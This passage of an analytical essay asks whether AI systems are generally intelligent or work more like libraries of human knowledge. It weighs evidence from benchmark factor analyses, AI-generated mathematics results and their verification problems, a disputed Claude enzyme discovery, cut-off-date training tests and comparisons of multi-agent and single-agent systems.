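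Hassabis's examples of science and the jet airliner are good evidence that humans as a whole can master problems their ancestors never faced. They are weaker evidence that each human brain is general, because no single person invented either. An individual who can learn to fly an airliner is versatile, but they are learning from people who already know how.

Psychologists use "general" in yet another way. The g factor is general because it links scores on different tests, however high or low those scores are. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models, using scores from 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. In people, such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes the factor look stronger, but the factor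 still accounted for 77 per cent after Krakauer removed this trend.

He also found that the factor had weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those from the following six months. Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised as developers try different designs and give them tools. Each group had only seven models, though, so a few unusual ones could have caused much of the difference.

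Krakauer's result doesn't show whether any of the models has reached human level. If every model did very badly on every test, but some did slightly better than others on all of them, a single factor could still account for nearly all the variation in scores. His result is a good reason not to use "general" in the psychologists' sense to support a claim about AGI.

### One person or a whole society

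Some writers conclude that the individual is the wrong standard. The linguist Celeste Rodríguez Louro has argued in an essay for a collective view of human intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) develops the idea at length, using examples from law. A language model may have been trained on centuries of court judgments, but it has never settled a dispute or written an opinion that later judges relied on. Bakshi thinks an important part of human intelligence lies in this continuing process of reinterpreting and adding to what people inherited. Another part lies in institutions such as courts, which help people deal with problems no individual could manage in one lifetime.

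Having the results of a tradition differs from taking part in it. The law changes when judges meet cases that earlier judges did not expect, and reading old judgments doesn't by itself change it. But most people have never written a judgment or improved a tool that others went on to use, and we don't doubt that they are intelligent. If taking part in a tradition is necessary for general intelligence, then taking part must include ordinary things such as teaching a child or arguing with a neighbour. It would then be harder to say what a language model that teaches and argues is missing.

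Bakshi makes the claim cautiously. There is good evidence that human achievements depend on shared knowledge and institutions, but Bakshi accepts that it is harder to show that a system must take part in them to be generally intelligent. Bakshi also leaves open whether a single machine with human-level abilities would lack general intelligence or only something that a society has.

The right human comparison for a machine depends on the job, so even if human intelligence is mostly collective, not every machine should have to match a society. A hospital that wants to know whether a system can read X-rays as well as a radiologist should compare it with radiologists. If a company says its system can replace a research laboratory, the comparison should be with a whole laboratory, including its equipment and the arguments between its members, over a period long enough for the laboratory to discover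 something.

Language models make it harder to choose which humans to use as the standard, because a model has learned from the writing of millions of people, while a radiologist, for example, has read a tiny part of it. When the model can supply more facts than the radiologist, it is largely drawing on what other people found out. A hospital may not care where the knowledge came from as long as the diagnosis is right. But a test of how much the model can work out for itself would have to give both of them a problem that nobody had solved before.

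## Evidence on whether AI systems can add to inherited knowledge

In 2026 AI companies began to publish answers to previously unsolved problems, mostly in mathematics. These answers are relevant to a disagreement about what a language model is. Some researchers see it as an early form of intelligent agent, which might make discoveries as a scientist does. Others think it is more like a library, which helps people use what others have already found.

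### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend the library view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. They argue that a model lets people use information that others have accumulated, and that thinking of the model mainly as an agent is a mistake.

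Shalizi (2025), who wrote the article with Farrell, Gopnik and James Evans, explains that knowledge can pass from one mind to another only through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how this happens, as printing did. He describes language models as a new form of information retrieval rather than as minds. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

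Farrell and colleagues propose a way to understand the models without setting permanent limits on what they can do. If the models work like a better library, they should help readers find results they had missed, and may help them combine two results. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson used only published findings to suggest that fish oil might help these patients, an idea nobody had published before.

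A retrieval system can contribute to new discoveries when people have already written down all the pieces. It is likely to do badly when a piece is missing, and to need someone else to choose a question worth asking and recognise a good answer. A model that regularly managed without this help would still carry human knowledge to its users, but comparing it to a library would leave out its own important contribution to discovery.

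One reason to expect AI systems to do more than retrieve existing knowledge is that developers no longer train them only on text. Developers also have models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to the successful attempts. This is closer to individual learning than to reading, although people supply the problems and the checking software.

### From finding papers to finding proofs

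In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This is what one would expect of a very good library, and it was useful because the papers were scattered and used different terms for the same things.

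The position changed within a year. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accepts that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten more results, this time from GPT-6 Astra. They came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and that the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten had been peer reviewed.

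eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* raised a different objection. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems, but did not disclose how many there were, what the failures cost or how much guidance people had given. Ten successes in twelve attempts would mean something very different from ten in ten thousand. The article called for a list of open problems, fixed in advance, on which every failure would count.

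### A fixed list of open problems

Epoch released a list of this kind on 1 September. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open problems on his website because they looked hardest and most interesting. He wanted only problems whose solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests whether a model can prove or disprove mathematical conjectures in Lean. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet connection, but it can search a copy of 476,000 pure mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it has to produce a result that isn't in those papers.

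Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. Its score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was near-perfect, but mathematicians had already solved those problems. Bloom included only Erdős problems that nobody had solved, so the human score was zero when the benchmark began. He also excluded Erdős problems that an AI had already solved, though he estimates that only three to five of those were of this calibre.

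By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved. Some solutions came from Epoch's own less systematic attempts, some of which had larger budgets, and others came from outsiders, who may or may not have used AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release. The total therefore doesn't measure any one system's performance. The solutions could not have been in the training data of any model Epoch had evaluated, since the latest knowledge cut-off their developers had published was June 2026.

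Astra's two proofs are evidence against the strictest version of the library view, on which a model can only return what people put in. But the proofs may not contain a new idea, because a long search through known techniques might be enough to solve some Erdős problems. Mathematicians could judge this by checking whether the proofs contain a method they can use elsewhere.

### The 722 manuscripts

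The OpenAI release came on 6 October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* describes 722 preprints covering 372 groups of related results, in fields from algebra to mathematical logic. An unreleased OpenAI model produced them. The release is easier to assess than the August announcement because OpenAI also published how many problems it had tried, roughly 4,000 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

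| | Problems attempted | Results claimed | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, August | not disclosed | 10 | Lean proofs for the results |
| Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 | 2 | Lean proofs, checked against fixed statements |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, October | about 4,000 | 372 groups | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough guide to the model's success rate, because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The problems also weren't Bloom's, so the model could have scored higher than Astra by attempting easier ones.

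Some of the results are wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within 24 hours. OpenAI had found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. It also revised 14 more papers, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. These 17 papers are about 2 per cent of the manuscripts, but that figure covers only the problems OpenAI's own early checks caught, so it doesn't estimate how many manuscripts contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that, according to a company representative, about half of the results had gone out without full verification.

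At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the majority, which no computer has checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That list would help mathematicians see whether the model does well only where existing techniques come close to an answer.

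### What a computer check leaves open

One of the most famous claims shows why a Lean proof may not be enough to verify the paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the Lean check gives less assurance about the paper than readers may suppose.

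The other claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard account of subatomic forces. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, which it called part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties are also established. A computer can confirm every step of a proof without showing that it proves what the press release claimed. After OpenAI's advisers released the full 1,147-page manuscript, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs. He is a severe critic of the whole project, and the physicists had not yet finished assessing the remaining parts.

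Readability matters because cumulative culture depends on other people being able to use a discovery. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If nobody can follow a proof, mathematicians learn that a statement is true but gain no method for the next problem.

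But a correct proof in an awkward form may still become part of what people know if another AI system explains it. Woit notes that when the Yang–Mills advisers released the Lean code without the explanation, other groups had AI agents writing their own explanations within hours.

Whether AI systems can choose what to work on is another test of the library view. Some of the questions in the October release were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. If they are right, the model did much more than retrieve knowledge. It did part of what Jens Reimer did when he decided what might keep a kayak straight. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or answer Scientific American's question about this, so the suspicion has not been confirmed.

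### Who discovered the enzyme?

Sources can also be private. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A similar dispute arose in biology the same month, and much more about it is public.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's researchers asked for interesting examples that nobody had characterised. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases, looked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study.

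One Claude agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of certain viruses that attack bacteria, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase. It recognised that the pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature to see whether anyone had described them. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that researchers already knew of the reverse transcriptase, and that Claude's apparent contribution was to see that the repeats and a neighbouring gene might matter. Human scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody knows what the system does.

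Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an Irish Times reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. His group had found the associated RNA more than a year earlier, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later retrieved. The group had not published any of this work.

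Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he can't prove his work was used. He told CNN, in an article carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he now thinks it more likely that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

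This could have happened in several ways without anyone's private chats leaking. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that covered the enzymes, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months. The researchers gave the agents five reverse transcriptases as examples and have not published their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people behind the paper are senior molecular biologists. The lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know that odd repeats near an interesting gene deserve a closer look, and a model can learn the same thing from training text about the history of CRISPR.

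The agents may instead have reached the same conclusion from the same DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). When several groups search the same databases for the same kind of thing, some will find it at about the same time.

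If Claude had no access to Mestre's work, it innovated in the same sense as the person who bends a wire into a hook, because the solution was new to it, even though Mestre found it first. Claude may still have added little to what specialists knew, since Mestre's group already had the finding. But the group had not yet published it, so Claude may have made it public sooner.

Even complete records might not show how to divide the credit between Claude and the biologists who directed it. Suppose the biologists had a 10 per cent chance of finding the system in one day without Claude, Claude had a 10 per cent chance with a vague instruction from a novice, and the two together had an 80 per cent chance. Taking away either Claude or the biologists would lower the chance by 70 percentage points. If each received credit for the difference they made, the total would be 140 points for a result that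 had only an 80 per cent chance. Most of the success comes from the combination, and subtraction can't assign it to either side.

Researchers could still find out which inputs mattered by repeating the search with different instructions, without the five examples, or with novices directing it. If Claude found the repeats every time, the biologists' guidance would matter less than Mestre suspects.

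### Tests with a cut-off date

Researchers can also test whether a model can go beyond its sources by training it only on text from before a certain date and checking whether it can reach a later discovery. Demis Hassabis has proposed an ambitious version of this cut-off test, in which a model that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

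Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and colleagues published a simpler test in 2019. They trained a program on the abstracts of millions of scientific papers, mostly about materials, to learn which words appear in similar contexts. The program then ranked materials by how similar the contexts of their names were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that can turn heat into electricity. The researchers considered only materials that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectricity. To compare the rankings with later research, they repeated this using only abstracts published up to various past years. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years.

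The program could not reason about heat or electricity. As Swanson did with fish oil, it combined what different people had written, so its success fits the library view well. It also predicted what researchers would study, which is easier than predicting what will work.

Newer tests use language models that can write an argument. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released one called talkie, trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few computer programs, which nobody had written before 1931, and asked it to write new ones. It could only solve very simple problems or make small changes to an example. Given a function that disguised a message by shifting its letters, it made a small but real inference, replacing a plus sign with a minus to write the function that recovers the message.

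Michael Hla trained another model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the experiments that led to modern physics. The model sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla considered the model too small to reason much. The choice of experiments also helped the model, because Hla already knew which results were important, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work that out from many puzzling results.

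Later knowledge can also enter through the training text. A scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and catalogues often give the wrong date. One version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. Developers may let in more by using a modern model to teach the old one to hold a conversation. If such a model produced general relativity, its developers would have to rule out the possibility that its billions of words of training text included even a footnote about Einstein.

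A failure would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model, so the model might fail because it was trained on too little text to reason well about anything. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it tried to settle the enzyme dispute by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began his work in 2022, because models from that time could not have run the search.

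FrontierMath Erdős avoids these problems by setting the cut-off in the present. The answers can't leak, because nobody has written them down, and the model can be as strong as its developers can make it. But no one knows beforehand which of the 68 conjectures can be resolved with current knowledge, whereas in a historical test we know that at least one person made the discovery with the knowledge then available.

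### Can agents build on each other's work?

All of these tests count the model as a single discoverer, even though the enzyme search used 950 agents. Some researchers have tested whether populations of AI agents can produce something like cumulative culture.

Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues published one of the clearest demonstrations in 2024. Their agents learned by trial and error to play simple games, such as visiting a set of goals in a hidden order or finding a short route between several points. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation for part of the time but also had to act alone. Performance improved over the generations, and the later agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

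People showed the opposite pattern in Derex's 2024 totem game experiment, where those who worked alone for several sessions beat the chains. One likely reason is that the human chains spent much of their time rebuilding old tools, whereas the agents could follow a predecessor straight to the goals. Artificial agents also tend to get stuck in habits they learn early, so starting again with a fresh learner can help them more than it helps people. Cook and colleagues found accumulation only when training balanced learning from others with independent learning. Boyd and colleagues say something similar about when copying helps a population.

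In the same year, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues studied groups of language-model agents playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items such as water and fire to make new ones such as steam. Groups whose connections changed over time discovered more items than groups in which every agent always saw what the others had done. Derex and Boyd had found much the same with students. But lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online, so the agents may have recalled some recipes rather than discovered them. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the total number of items, because agents in both could have recalled the same recipes.

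Both experiments used small, closed games whose designers had fixed every possible discovery in advance. The results show that agents can accumulate knowledge, but not that they can add to what people know.

Some researchers nevertheless expect general intelligence to appear first in groups of machines. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might search legal records, another analyse data and a third write software. None would have human-level ability across many tasks, but a network that passed work between them might. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They argue by analogy with cultural evolution and with earlier transitions in the history of life,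 such as the evolution of multicellular organisms.

The analogy makes the idea plausible but does not show that it applies to current models. Cells in a body specialise, and people in a society know different things, whereas copies of one model differ only in their instructions, their tools and the input they have received since they started.

### Groups and single agents with equal computing

As with groups of people, a group of agents may do better than one agent only because it does more work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks, but that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) as an ordinary chat. On a related test of finding information online, the number of tokens used accounted on its own for 80 per cent of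 the variation in performance.

Yubin Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison later that year by giving single agents and groups the same tools and token budgets. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Agents in a group use part of their token budget on messages to each other, which helps only if they can work separately most of the time.

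The enzyme search is easy to divide among agents, since each can examine a stretch of DNA without knowing what the others have found. According to Goel, the whole analysis took about 210 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a single agent would need about seven weeks to process them, or less if it read faster than it wrote. The 950 agents finished in less than a day, but their advantage may have been only speed, since nothing in the published account suggests that they noticed anything a single agent would have missed given enough time.

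A proof is harder to divide among agents, though several can try different approaches and share what fails. FrontierMath Erdős would allow a direct comparison of a model's results with and without subagents, because Epoch's software lets a model delegate work to them and counts their work toward the $300 limit. Epoch could run the same model with delegation switched off and count how many conjectures it still resolves. But Astra solved only two of the 68, so only a very large difference would be detectable.
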